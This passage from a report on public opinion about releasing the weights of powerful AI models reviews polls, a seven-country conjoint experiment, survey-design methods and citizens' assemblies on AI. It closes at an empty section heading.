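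Fathom's respondents may also have been friendlier to AI than AIPI's. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Fathom's respondents were excited about AI, 23 percent were concerned and 35 percent were both. In AIPI's June poll, 56 percent were more concerned than excited and only 18 percent were more excited. Part of the gap must come from the answer options, because AIPI offered a neutral option where Fathom offered "both". But the two surveys, taken in the same year, differ on whether excitement or concern is more common, so it's unwise to base a conclusion about open weights on either alone.

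The last argument for openness concerns Britain's dependence on American AI. In *UK Compass*, 69 percent thought that relying on American AI makes the UK too dependent on foreign powers, and 15 percent thought it keeps the country competitive. An open-weight model would help with one kind of dependence, because no American company could cut off a British user's own copy.

Whether this would satisfy the 69 percent depends on what bothers them. Diffusion also ran focus groups with 48 people in April 2026, and two participants had quite different complaints. An NHS data analyst objected to "a particular approach to how technology and power work" that happens to be concentrated in California. Having one's own copy of a model partly meets that objection. A grandmother in Birmingham complained that the systems "are created in an American way with their own values". Downloading a model does not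 remove what it learned in training, though fine-tuning might change some of it. And a British organisation that wanted the most capable open model in late 2026 would be choosing a Chinese one, which many people worried about foreign powers might like even less.

*UK Compass* ran a small experiment on how naming another country affects answers. It randomly split its sample into three groups and asked how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI. When the question mentioned no other country, 53 percent called this extremely or very important. The figure was 63 percent when the question contrasted it with relying on US technology, and 55 percent when the question ended "before China does". Based on the survey's stated margin of error, two groups must differ by more than about 6.5 points to rule out chance, so mentioning the US had a real effect, but mentioning China may have had none.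 Answers to a British question about open weights could shift by a similar amount depending on which country's models it mentioned. The report also advises campaigners on how to win support for AI regulation, so its choice of questions calls for the same caution as AIPI's.

### An experiment in seven countries

The largest recent multi-country study is an experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, with at least 2,000 in each country.

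They used a method called a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between whole packages instead of answering about one policy at a time. Each respondent saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side, picked one and rated both. The proposals varied in three features, each with two possible values:

- the purpose, which was either people's safety or technological innovation;
- the author of the rules, either government authorities or technology firms;
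- the level, either national or international.

That makes eight possible packages. A computer drew the pairs at random and never paired a package with itself. Each respondent judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected their choices.

The purpose of the rules mattered most to respondents. They chose a package of national rules, written by government to promote innovation, about 44 percent of the time. When the same package had safety as its purpose, they chose it about 56 percent of the time, a difference of 12.5 points. Having government rather than firms write the rules added only 2.9 points, as did making the rules international rather than national.

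The 12.5 points understate how often people preferred safety, because some pairs had the same purpose on both sides and it could not affect the choice. Any given package could meet seven others, and three of those seven share its purpose. In the remaining four-sevenths of the pairs, the share who picked safety over innovation works out at

50 + ⅞ × (effect in points)

or about 61 percent overall. The table gives the effect for each country, with its margin of error, and the share this formula implies.

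| Country | Effect of safety instead of innovation | Implied share choosing safety when the two packages differ in purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 22.2 points (± 2.4) | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 (± 1.4) | 68% |
| US | 16.8 (± 1.5) | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 (± 3.4) | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 (± 1.8) | 58% |
| India | 3.0 (± 3.2) | 53% |
| China | 1.3 (± 1.4) | 51% |

The American result of 65 to 35 is much less lopsided than Gallup's 80 to 9. The questions differ, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not let people answer "not sure". Careless answers also pull the shares towards 50, and about four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the preferences became only slightly stronger when the researchers excluded them. I take the experiment as a sign that the preference for safety is real, but that the large majorities in simple polls exaggerate how firmly people hold it when they have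 to weigh it against other goals.

The features did not include openness, and views on it can't be inferred from them, because either side of the dispute over open weights could argue that most of the winning package supports its position. Opponents of release would say that withholding weights protects people's safety, while supporters would say that outside researchers make models safer when they can examine them. Government authorities could write rules that either forbid or protect publishing weights.

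The experiment suggests that American and British results may not hold in China, where most of the capable open-weight models come from. Chinese respondents had no clear preference for safety over innovation, although a small one appeared when the researchers removed the survey weights. Yet their general support for regulating AI was the highest of the seven countries, at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7, and they preferred government-written rules to company-written ones by 10.5 points, also the largest gap. People in an autocracy may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they trust companies more than the government. If the answers are sincere, the Chinese public may care more about whether the state has approved a release from a company such as Moonshot than about whether the release is cautious.

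## How to write and test a survey question on open release

Depending on the poll, between 55 and 77 percent of Americans said in 2026 that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, set out the questions from five national polls. The lowest and highest figures both come from the second half of September. CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research, and 55 percent chose slowing down or stopping. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and offered slowing down or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", which 77 percent chose. Chance could explain about 4 of those 22 points. Wording probably explains much of the rest, but perhaps not all of it, because the polls used different samples a week apart.

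The general direction of opinion varies less between surveys than the size of the majority. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of attitudes to AI. All five found more negative views than positive ones, although the positive share was 9 percent in Pew's survey and 34 percent in Quinnipiac's. On open release, however, the wording could decide which side gets the majority, because few people have heard anything about model weights, whereas most have heard at least something about AI.

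### Find out what respondents already know

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. If a share *s* of people never change sides and the rest toss a coin, the share giving the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3, so on this model only 3 in 10 people had a real opinion.

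Converse also found that people's answers in 1956 and 1958 predicted their 1960 answers equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers would have predicted better. The pattern fits a public in which a minority holds firm views and everyone else answers more or less at random.

Other researchers dispute this. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, reanalyzed the same interviews and argued that people can have an attitude and still vary their answers. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-choice question twice within one survey. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent changed their answer within minutes. Jenke and King attribute much of this to ordinary human randomness, because people waver even when they know which option is better. In one experiment, they told respondents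 that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote in four races. About 45 percent did not vote consistently.

Jenke and King write about major political issues and accept that everyone lacks preferences on some subjects, so Converse's explanation remains plausible for open release. Pollsters can test this with Jenke and King's method, asking the question twice with several others in between. Answers are about as steady as those on ordinary politics if about 23 percent of respondents switch sides, but most respondents are guessing if the figure is close to 50 percent.

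Some people will give an opinion on a policy that doesn't exist, even though they can't have had one beforehand. HuffPost's *Beware* recounts how George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which was never a real law. In a series of surveys on fictitious or unknown laws, between 20 and 40 percent of respondents gave an opinion. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that 18 percent took a side when YouGov repeated the experiment in Britain.

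Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, found that people work out what the question probably means and then answer from their party loyalties and the political debates of the day, so their answers are not purely random. When HuffPost and YouGov told Americans in 2013 that President Obama wanted to repeal the imaginary act, 39 percent of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3 percent of Democrats. A question that mentions Trump, Meta or China could similarly measure opinions of them rather than of open release.

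A pollster should therefore check what people know before explaining anything. Asking them to rate their own knowledge is not enough. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, people who called themselves advanced or expert held views similar to those of people who scored low on a knowledge test. A factual question works better:

> As far as you know, can people download some AI models and run them on their own computers, without going through the company that made them? *Yes / No / Not sure*

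Some people will guess "yes" when asked whether they have heard of something, so including an invented item helps to identify careless respondents. In a survey of registered voters, Caltech included a fictional technology company called Moros, and 1.8 percent claimed to have heard of it. Asking whether people recognize a brand name is a poor substitute for testing their knowledge. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 67 percent had heard of "Meta AI / Llama", but someone can know Meta's chatbot without knowing that Llama's weights are available to download.

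If non-attitudes are distorting the result, people who know or care about the subject may answer quite differently from the rest. *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences* (Cobb and Nance, 2011) found this in North Carolina. Supporters of trade agreements outnumbered opponents among people who rarely or never thought about trade, but opponents led by about two to one among those who thought about it often. That group was only 17 percent of 663 respondents, so the ratio is rough, but which side led clearly depended on whom the pollster counted. A poll on open release should report results both for everyone and for those who passed the knowledge check, since a release will also affect the people who didn't pass.

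### Choose the words

"Open source" is short and is the term respondents are most likely to know. But it brings a good reputation from ordinary software, and some people will think it means free of charge. "Release the weights" is accurate but means nothing to most people, which is why AIPI simplified its 2023 question. "Let anyone download, run and change the model" describes what happens, though "anyone" is too broad for the largest models and may make respondents think of criminals.

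Experiments on a real law suggest that this choice matters. Best and McDermott (2007), in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, varied the wording and answer options of questions about the USA Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law that most Americans knew little about. Reported opinion changed greatly with both, because uninformed people searched the question for clues.

The wording of a question may have had a similar effect in AI polling. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9 percent of Americans expected more good than harm from it. Two months later Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, asked a similar question without that description and got 48 percent. Its survey also offered more answer options and used a different sample, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the description.

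Pollsters can catch misunderstandings by asking a few dozen people what they pictured when they answered. When Americans hear "AI", they most often think first of chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Someone thinking of a chatbot could take "download the model" to mean installing an app on a phone, and then wonder why anyone objects. Adding "run it on their own computers and change it" to the question makes that misreading less likely.

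People's answers can also depend on what they picture. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports on follow-up interviews that the survey firm Second Raven conducted with 500 US adults. Among people who considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62 percent said the benefits were greater than the drawbacks and 10 percent disagreed. Among those who also considered society, 31 percent said the benefits were greater and 39 percent disagreed. The firm has an interest in showing that ordinary polls miss things, but follow-up interviews on open release would be inexpensive and might reveal a similar split.

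### Say which models, and what happens otherwise

A question about "AI models" in general covers thousands of small models that people have already downloaded, and few critics of open release want to restrict those. "Powerful" is vague and sounds dangerous. "The most capable models" is closer to the dispute, but the phrase will cover different models within months, so the pollster needs to give the date of the survey.

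The third possibility is to ask about models that fail a stated safety test and, separately, about models that pass it. The first question is close to useless alone, since few people will want to release a model that has just failed. Asking both distinguishes people who object to open release itself, and so oppose it in both cases, from people who want testing and oppose release only after a failure. If hardly anyone answers the two questions differently, respondents may have overlooked the test result.

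The question should also name an alternative. Otherwise some people will imagine that the company would scrap the model, and others that it would keep the model secret. There are at least three realistic alternatives:

- **Hosted access.** Naming this option tells respondents that they would not lose the chatbot.
- **Delayed release.** The company publishes the weights after a fixed period, such as six months. The question has to say what the delay is for, such as fixing security flaws that the model could exploit.
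- **Access for vetted researchers.** This preserves much of the benefit to science but not the benefit to small companies or hospitals.

If all of these appeared in one list with immediate release, people who favour caution would divide among three answers while supporters of openness would have one, so immediate release could come first with 30 percent of responses. An advocate on the other side could add the three cautious answers together and announce that 70 percent oppose open release, although many of those respondents may find it acceptable. The alternatives offered can greatly affect the result. In AIPI's January 2025 poll, a ban on larger systems lost most of its support once safety mandates were the alternative.

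It is safer to ask about each policy separately and find out which ones people could live with. In *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, respondents rated proposals from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". For a plan to test AI programs before use, 70 percent gave a score above 5, 15 percent gave exactly 5 and 15 percent gave a lower score. On open release, such a scale might show that most people prefer hosted access but can tolerate a delayed release.

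### Balance the arguments

A survey question that includes arguments needs to give both sides. Rethink Priorities tested this informally in April 2023, when an open letter was calling for a pause in some AI research. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause, and one version of its question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities instead wrote that "some" had signed, added that others disagreed, and found 51 percent support. But YouGov still found 60 percent support when it included an opposing statement, so Rethink Priorities' lower figure may be partly due to its sample.

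Firmer evidence comes from a randomized experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. A one-sided argument about one consequence of AI can evidently change people's views on AI policy.

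Equal numbers of arguments are not enough if one side gets vivid cases and the other gets principles. For open release, a fair pair might be:

> *For:* Hospitals and small companies could adapt the model to their needs without sending private data to the company that made it.
>
> *Against:* Criminals could remove the model's safeguards, and the company that made it could not take it back.

Each argument is about a specific group of people and something concrete that they could do. The pollster should show the two arguments in random order and record the order each person saw, to check whether people tend to favor the argument they read last. The Pew Research Center (2026) does this with answer options, reversing the order for some respondents and recording it in the data.

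People can find arguments on both sides convincing, so asking whether an argument is convincing doesn't reveal which side they are on. In the Maryland survey, 83 percent found one argument for testing AI programs convincing and 69 percent found one argument against it convincing, so at least 52 percent found both convincing. A campaigner could have reported a large majority for either side by showing people only that side's argument.

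### Offer "not sure", and be careful with the middle

When Bishop's team offered respondents the answer that they hadn't thought much about the issue, the share with an opinion on the imaginary act fell from 24 to 4 percent. This is a strong reason for surveys on a subject as obscure as open release to offer "not sure" as an answer instead of recording it only when someone volunteers it.

A middle answer is harder to interpret. Roser notes that 37 percent of respondents in Pew's survey took the middle answer when asked whether AI made them more concerned or more excited. Some of them surely have mixed feelings, but on less familiar subjects most people who choose the middle have no opinion. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked people in Britain about nanotechnology, genetically modified food and the European Commission, then asked everyone who had chosen "neither"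 what they meant. Only 13 to 25 percent, depending on the subject, said their opinion was right in the middle. Most of the others had no opinion and had chosen "neither" to avoid saying so.

A middle answer and a "not sure" option may also attract the same people. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 1 percent of respondents were not sure whether the government had done too little or too much to regulate AI, but 33 percent were not sure whether federal or state government should take the lead. The first question offered a middle answer, "about the right amount", which 26 percent chose. The second question had no middle answer, but it was probably also harder, so the lack of one probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

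Some researchers worry that "not sure" lets people with real but weak opinions avoid the effort of answering. Cobb and Nance mention this debate. In their question about trade agreements, they left out a "no opinion" answer, partly because their survey company advised against one online, and offered "neutral" instead. The 51 percent who chose "neutral" were then pressed to pick a side, which turned a slight lead for opponents into a majority in favour.

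A pollster asking about open release could offer "support", "oppose" and "not sure", and then ask the unsure which way they lean. The published results should keep the two sets of answers separate, because adding the leaners to the main figure could produce a majority that consists largely of guesses, as seems to have happened in North Carolina. If the pollster also wants a middle answer, it should be a specific policy, such as release after a safety test, because people who don't know would choose "neither" and no longer be counted as unsure.

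### Testing three versions against each other

Comparing polls by different companies rarely shows what caused a difference, because too many things vary at once. A split-sample experiment solves this by giving randomly chosen parts of one sample questions that differ in a single element. Suppose a pollster wants to know how much the name of the practice matters:

> Some companies are deciding what to do with their most capable AI models. One option is to **[wording]**. The other is to keep the model on the company's own computers and let people use it through a website or app. Which would you prefer, or are you not sure?

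The three wordings are:

- make the model open source
- release the model's weights
- let anyone download the model, run it on their own computers and change it

Everything else stays the same, and a computer assigns each respondent to a version at random. The three groups then differ only by chance. This works fairly well even with an opt-in panel. Any bias in the panel affects all the groups, so the difference between versions is more trustworthy than the measured level of support, which may be wrong.

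The number of people needed per version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the level of support and *d* is the difference the pollster wants to be able to detect. For 10 points near 50 percent support, this is 7.84 × 0.5/0.01, or about 390 people.

The result of 390 people in each group helps explain the two constants, 1.96 and 0.84. At that size, the difference between two versions has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of 3.6 points. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, the pollster counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 7 points. If the true difference is 10 points, the poll has an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of more than 7 points, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The 0.84 is the distance, in standard errors, between 7 and 10 points.

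Three versions therefore take about 1,170 people, roughly the size of an ordinary national poll. But three versions make three possible comparisons, which raises the risk of at least one false alarm to as much as 15 percent. Lowering that risk to 5 percent takes about 520 people per version. Uneven weighting also reduces precision. AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults has a stated margin of error of 2.9 points, which a simple random sample of about 1,140 would match. With similar weighting, each version would need about 730 people instead of the original 390.

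The table gives four invented sets of results. Each cell shows the percentages of respondents who prefer open release, who prefer the hosted model, and who are not sure.

| "Open source" | "Release the weights" | "Let anyone download…" | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 – 40 – 15 | 44 – 39 – 17 | 43 – 42 – 15 | The name makes little difference |
| 55 – 30 – 15 | 42 – 41 – 17 | 41 – 43 – 16 | "Open source" attracts support of its own |
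| 44 – 40 – 16 | 28 – 26 – 46 | 43 – 41 – 16 | Many people don't know what weights are |
| 50 – 32 – 18 | 48 – 33 – 19 | 35 – 50 – 15 | People like release less when the question describes it |

The first pattern would make it reasonable to compare polls that use different terms, although a test of this size could easily miss a 5-point difference. The second would mean that a poll on "open source" is not good evidence of support for publishing weights.

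In the third pattern, support for release is 16 points lower in the "weights" version than in the "open source" version, but so many more people are unsure that the balance between support and opposition hardly changes. Anyone who looked only at the support figures would wrongly conclude that the word "weights" turns people against release. If people who had failed the knowledge check instead rarely answered "unsure" to the "weights" version, they would probably be guessing.

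The fourth pattern has two possible explanations. People may dislike the practice once they understand it, or the word "anyone" may have alarmed them. A second experiment could settle this by comparing responses to "let anyone download" and "let people and organisations download".

Testing whether wording mainly affects people who failed the knowledge check would also be useful, but it takes a much larger sample. If half the respondents pass, detecting a 10-point difference in the wording effect between those who passed and those who failed takes four times as many people, or nearly 1,600 per version.

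### Briefing people before they answer

A pollster can inform people before asking their opinion, instead of looking for words that uninformed people will understand. The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults this way between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read an introduction to AI and its possible benefits and harms. For most proposals, they then read arguments from both sides, rated each argument, scored the proposal from 0 to 10 and finally said whether they favoured or opposed it. The survey took about 20 minutes. Experts from each side had checked the briefing and the arguments, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

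Respondents read five arguments for and five against the proposal to test AI programs before they make important decisions about people, and 79 percent ended up in favour. The arguments were not perfectly balanced. Those in favour included real cases, such as a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while those against were mostly general. On the other hand, the opposing argument came second in every pair.

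None of the survey's 40 questions mentions open-source models, open weights or downloading a model. The closest one proposes audits of AI programs already in use, which 78 percent favoured. If an audit found a problem, the company would have to fix the program and distribute a corrected version. A company can do this for a model it hosts, but it cannot correct copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and the survey did not mention this. The 78 percent figure therefore does not show what people would want done about a flawed open-weight model.

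Critics can fairly object that a briefing produces opinions the public doesn't hold. Hardly anyone outside the survey will read ten arguments about testing AI programs, so a politician who relied on the 79 percent could misjudge what voters think. The survey also recorded almost no "don't know" answers, so people who were still undecided apparently picked a side.

A briefed poll estimates what people would think after hearing a particular case, so it would be wrong to report the result as what "the public wants". But an unbriefed poll on open release does not reveal a settled opinion either. Respondents who have never heard of weights rely on a one-sentence explanation in the question, which usually nobody from the other side has checked.

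Repeating the survey doesn't answer the objection. If people take their cues from what they have just read, similar briefings will produce similar totals whether or not the opinions last. The similar support for testing in 2024 (81 percent) and 2025 (79 percent) therefore doesn't establish that opinion is stable. The survey also had no unbriefed group, so its results can't show how much the briefing changed people's answers.

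A briefed survey on open release could fill both gaps. The pollster would give a random half of the sample a briefing approved by both supporters and critics of open release, then ask everyone the same question. A month later, the pollster would ask everyone the question again, without a briefing. If the two halves still answered differently, the briefing's effect on opinion would have lasted beyond the first survey. If the difference had disappeared, the briefed half's original answers would have reflected first reactions to the arguments. Unlike participants in group deliberation, though, people reading a briefing alone can't question the experts who wrote it.

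## What citizens' assemblies have said about open models, and how to put the question to one

Apparently no citizens' assembly or deliberative poll has yet voted on whether developers should publish the weights of powerful AI models. Open source or open models came up in at least three exercises on AI while people were discussing something else. The closest to a recommendation came from a Swiss assembly, which asked for research funding and named an open model as a possible recipient.

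### The Swiss assembly of 2025

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who met for four days over two weekends in November 2025. The center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. The organisers set no specific question. On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, and talked with two members of parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts and listed the issues that mattered most to them. They cut the list to five on the third day, and wrote and approved 20 proposals on the last.

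None of the proposals concerns the release of weights or public ownership of models. One is for lasting public funding of AI research and development, with EPFL, ETH Zurich, other universities and the Apertus project as examples. Apertus is a language model developed by Swiss public institutions, including EPFL, which also released its weights. Members may have named it because it is Swiss, because no company made it, or because anyone can download it. The EPFL AI Center published neither their reasons nor any vote counts.

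The assembly also grouped four proposals under the heading "Democratize access to AI". They cover public education, expert advice and more money for sports clubs and the arts. Elsewhere the members asked for an independent audit body and a task force against cybercrime. Supporters of open weights could quote the heading selectively, and opponents could do the same with the requests for an audit body and a task force.

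Before the assembly, the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 734 people answered a questionnaire, which did not ask about open release. Of the respondents, 57 percent trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 percent for technology companies, so people might accept a university's open model more readily than a company's. But 81 percent were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, which is the main worry about publishing weights. Respondents could also pick up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21 percent of the choices, and equitable access received 5 percent. Only about one person in ten replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who knew little about AI.

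The EPFL AI Center offers the proposals as a basis for further debate. It names no authority that had promised to answer them.

### Three online exercises

Recursive Public was a 2023 pilot by the think tank Chatham House, the research organisation AI Objectives Institute, and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that runs online consultations on new laws. OpenAI funded it as one of ten projects in a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of participants: 528 people from around the world, 327 young people and 212 people in Taiwan. They joined through a website, newsletters and professional networks rather than being chosen by lot, and about half of the international group worked in or around AI.

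That group discussed what should be at the top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys AI, according to mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024). They used Polis, a website where participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. One statement held that global AI regulation should involve civil society, academia, industry and "the open source community"; 83 people agreed and 4 disagreed. Only those 87 of the 528 participants took a side, which is normal on Polis, where few participants vote on every statement. The statement is also about who should help shape the rules, so someone could agree with it and still want the rules to forbid some releases.

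Participants in Recursive Public generally agreed on statements about AI and power, including warnings that AI could concentrate control in companies or the state. Supporters of open weights share that worry. Participants were more divided on statements about security and geopolitics, the source of most arguments against release.

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran an exercise with OpenAI. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (CIP, 2023) reports that 1,000 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, income and region, took part over two weeks. CIP asked them what mattered most to them in making AI safe. They answered by repeatedly choosing between two statements, and could add their own. CIP then sorted all 136 statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score.

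"The role of open source" appears in a category of six statements about the structure of the AI industry. The category ranked seventh, but that is little evidence of what people think about release. A ranking of concerns measures how much people care about a subject, not which side they are on, and this category also covers monopolies and arms races. Someone who fears monopolies may want more open models, while someone who fears an arms race may want fewer.

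Six participants then met OpenAI staff at a roundtable. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. In a two-paragraph reply, it agreed that people's overreliance on AI needed better evaluation and listed work already under way, but it did not promise to change any decision.

In early 2024, 265 campaigners, creators and keepers of public collections used Polis to judge principles for regulating AI (Hong and Tarkowski, 2024, *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons*). They support the free sharing of knowledge, which makes them the people most likely to favour open models. They chose to join, and 95 percent said they understood AI or were experts in it. Public investment in computing power received 88 percent support, and public training data received 87 percent.

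Public computing power can train a closed model as easily as an open one. These participants also did not automatically extend their support for openness to AI. Only 48 percent agreed that the law must let noncommercial, public-interest projects train on copyrighted works, and 34 percent were unsure. The organisers asked them about principles on training data, creators' rights and public funding, but not about whether a developer should publish a finished model.

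| Exercise | Who took part | Time | Question | Result on open models | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people, drawn by weighted lot from volunteers | Four days | None set | Funding proposal that names Apertus; no vote count | Proposals offered for debate |
| Recursive Public, 2023 | 1,067 people in three self-selected groups | Online, plus one meeting in Taiwan | Priorities for AI; human rights and local culture | "Open source community" should help shape regulation, 83 to 4 | Results sent to OpenAI |
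| CIP with OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans matched to the census | Two weeks online, plus a roundtable of six | How to make AI safe for the public | Open source is part of a category ranked 7th of 15 | Short written reply from OpenAI |
| AI and the Commons, 2024 | 265 self-selected supporters of open sharing | About five weeks online | How to regulate generative AI | No principle on release | Organisers suggested revising two principles |

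### How many exercises asked about release

Meta has run three Community Forums with partners including Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. These are deliberative polls, in which participants answer the same questions before and after learning about a subject and discussing it. The 2022 forum, on harassment in virtual reality, had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, according to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The 2023 and 2024 forums, on generative AI, had more than 1,000 each. Their topics included chatbots' transparency with users, cultural sensitivities and data retention, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Landemore's examples do not include the release of model weights, although Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models in those years and could have asked the forums about it.

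The count so far is:

- **Release was the question:** no known exercise.
- **Openness came up, but release was not the question:** three. These are the Swiss assembly, Recursive Public and CIP's exercise with OpenAI.
- **Release was absent:** one, Meta's 2022 forum, which was not about AI models at all.

It isn't possible to tell whether eight others discussed open weights without their full question lists or final reports. They are the AI and the Commons exercise, where participants added many statements of their own; Meta's two forums on AI; a 2023 project in which CIP and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a chatbot; CIP's Global Dialogues; the Belgian citizens' panel on AI of 2024; the British People's Panel on AI of 2023; and the French consultation before the Paris AI summit of 2025. Until these are checked, it would be premature to claim that no assembly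 has discussed open weights.

The Global Dialogues are the most promising place to look because of their size. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds in 2025 with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. The organization's *Alignment Assemblies* also names "how and when to release models" among the important choices that a small group now makes for everyone else.

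Global citizens' assemblies on AI were still only proposals in September 2026. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly, then being set up, whose first subject was climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign backed by several research groups, aims to build community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly on how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI. Such an assembly would probably have to discuss open weights, since a slowdown would have less effect if anyone could download and improve the latest model.

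### How an assembly on release could work

A citizens' assembly begins with a learning phase and ends with deliberation and a vote, according to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025). The Swiss assembly took four days, but a subject as unfamiliar as model weights probably needs longer.

The remit should be a single question, because members with a free choice of issues may never reach this one. For example:

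> Under what conditions, if any, should a company in this country be free to publish the weights of its most capable AI models?

The words "if any" let members reject every release or answer that no conditions are needed. The organisers should state who will receive the answer and what powers that body has. A national government can regulate companies on its territory, but it can't stop Moonshot in Beijing from publishing a model.

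For selection, the Swiss method is a good start. Of the 734 people who returned the questionnaire, 177 were interested and free on all four days. These volunteers were not typical. Some 49 percent had a university-level education, compared with 44 percent of all respondents, and only 7 percent placed themselves well to the right in politics, compared with 11 percent. The organisers therefore gave each volunteer a different chance of selection. To turn a pool with 49.2 percent graduates into an assembly with 37.5 percent, which is what the Swiss ended up with, a draw has to give each non-graduate about 1.6 times a graduate's chance:

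(0.625/0.508) ÷ (0.375/0.492) ≈ 1.6

Stratified selection corrects only for traits that the organisers measure and balance. The Swiss draw balanced age, sex, education, canton and politics, but not views on AI, although the questionnaire had covered them. For an assembly on releasing model weights, people's general attitude to AI and their trust in technology companies may matter more than their canton. Organisers could include both in the draw and publish the resulting mix, to guard against later objections that they had selected too many AI enthusiasts.

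The size of an assembly affects how much outsiders can infer from its vote. If members were independent random picks from the public, a 24 to 16 vote in an assembly of 40 would be compatible with an evenly divided population, because the margin of error is about 15 points. Ruling out an even split would take 27 votes out of 40, or 60 out of 100. Even these thresholds are too low, because members spend days persuading one another, and one forceful speaker can move ten votes. A narrow result is therefore weak evidence of what another assembly would decide.

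Supporters and critics of open release should prepare the briefing together. A small board with equal numbers from each side could approve a common statement of facts and list the points it can't agree on. Each side would then choose its own witnesses, and the assembly's members could call others. At a minimum, the members need to understand that a developer can offer a hosted model instead of releasing the weights, that nobody can recall published weights, and that weaker open models are already in circulation. They should also hear from users of open models, such as a hospital or a small software company, and from people who deal with the harm, such as fraud investigators.

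Discussion works best in small groups that change from day to day, with trained facilitators who stop confident members from dominating. To address this, the Swiss organisers ran an exercise on unequal speaking time. Members should also be able to rewrite the options they are given. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that deliberative polls limit people to a fixed set of answers, while most policy problems are open-ended. But fixed answers are easier to compare before and after deliberation. An assembly on release can have both advantages if members fill in the same short questionnaire at the start and end, and write their own recommendation in between.

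The final vote should be secret. Members could rate each option separately as acceptable or not, so that those who favour caution don't split their votes among several similar rules. The organisers should publish every count, along with the reasons given by members on the losing side.

Someone then needs to respond to the assembly's recommendations. OpenAI's reply to CIP in 2023 shows that a bare promise to respond can require very little. A stronger duty would oblige the government or company to accept or reject each recommendation within, say, three months, with reasons, and to report a year later on what it had done. The Social Science Research Council has published a call for leaders in AI governance to create "docking points" where they hear and engage with the results of public deliberation. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*,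 Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online participation can attract many people and still have no real influence without commitment from institutions.

A company could go further and hand over the decision. *Democratising AI* (2023) suggests that this sometimes benefits companies by relieving them of choosing between groups that want opposite things. Open release involves such a choice, since any decision will anger either the researchers and small firms who want the weights or the people who fear misuse.

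### Assemblies are slow and models are not

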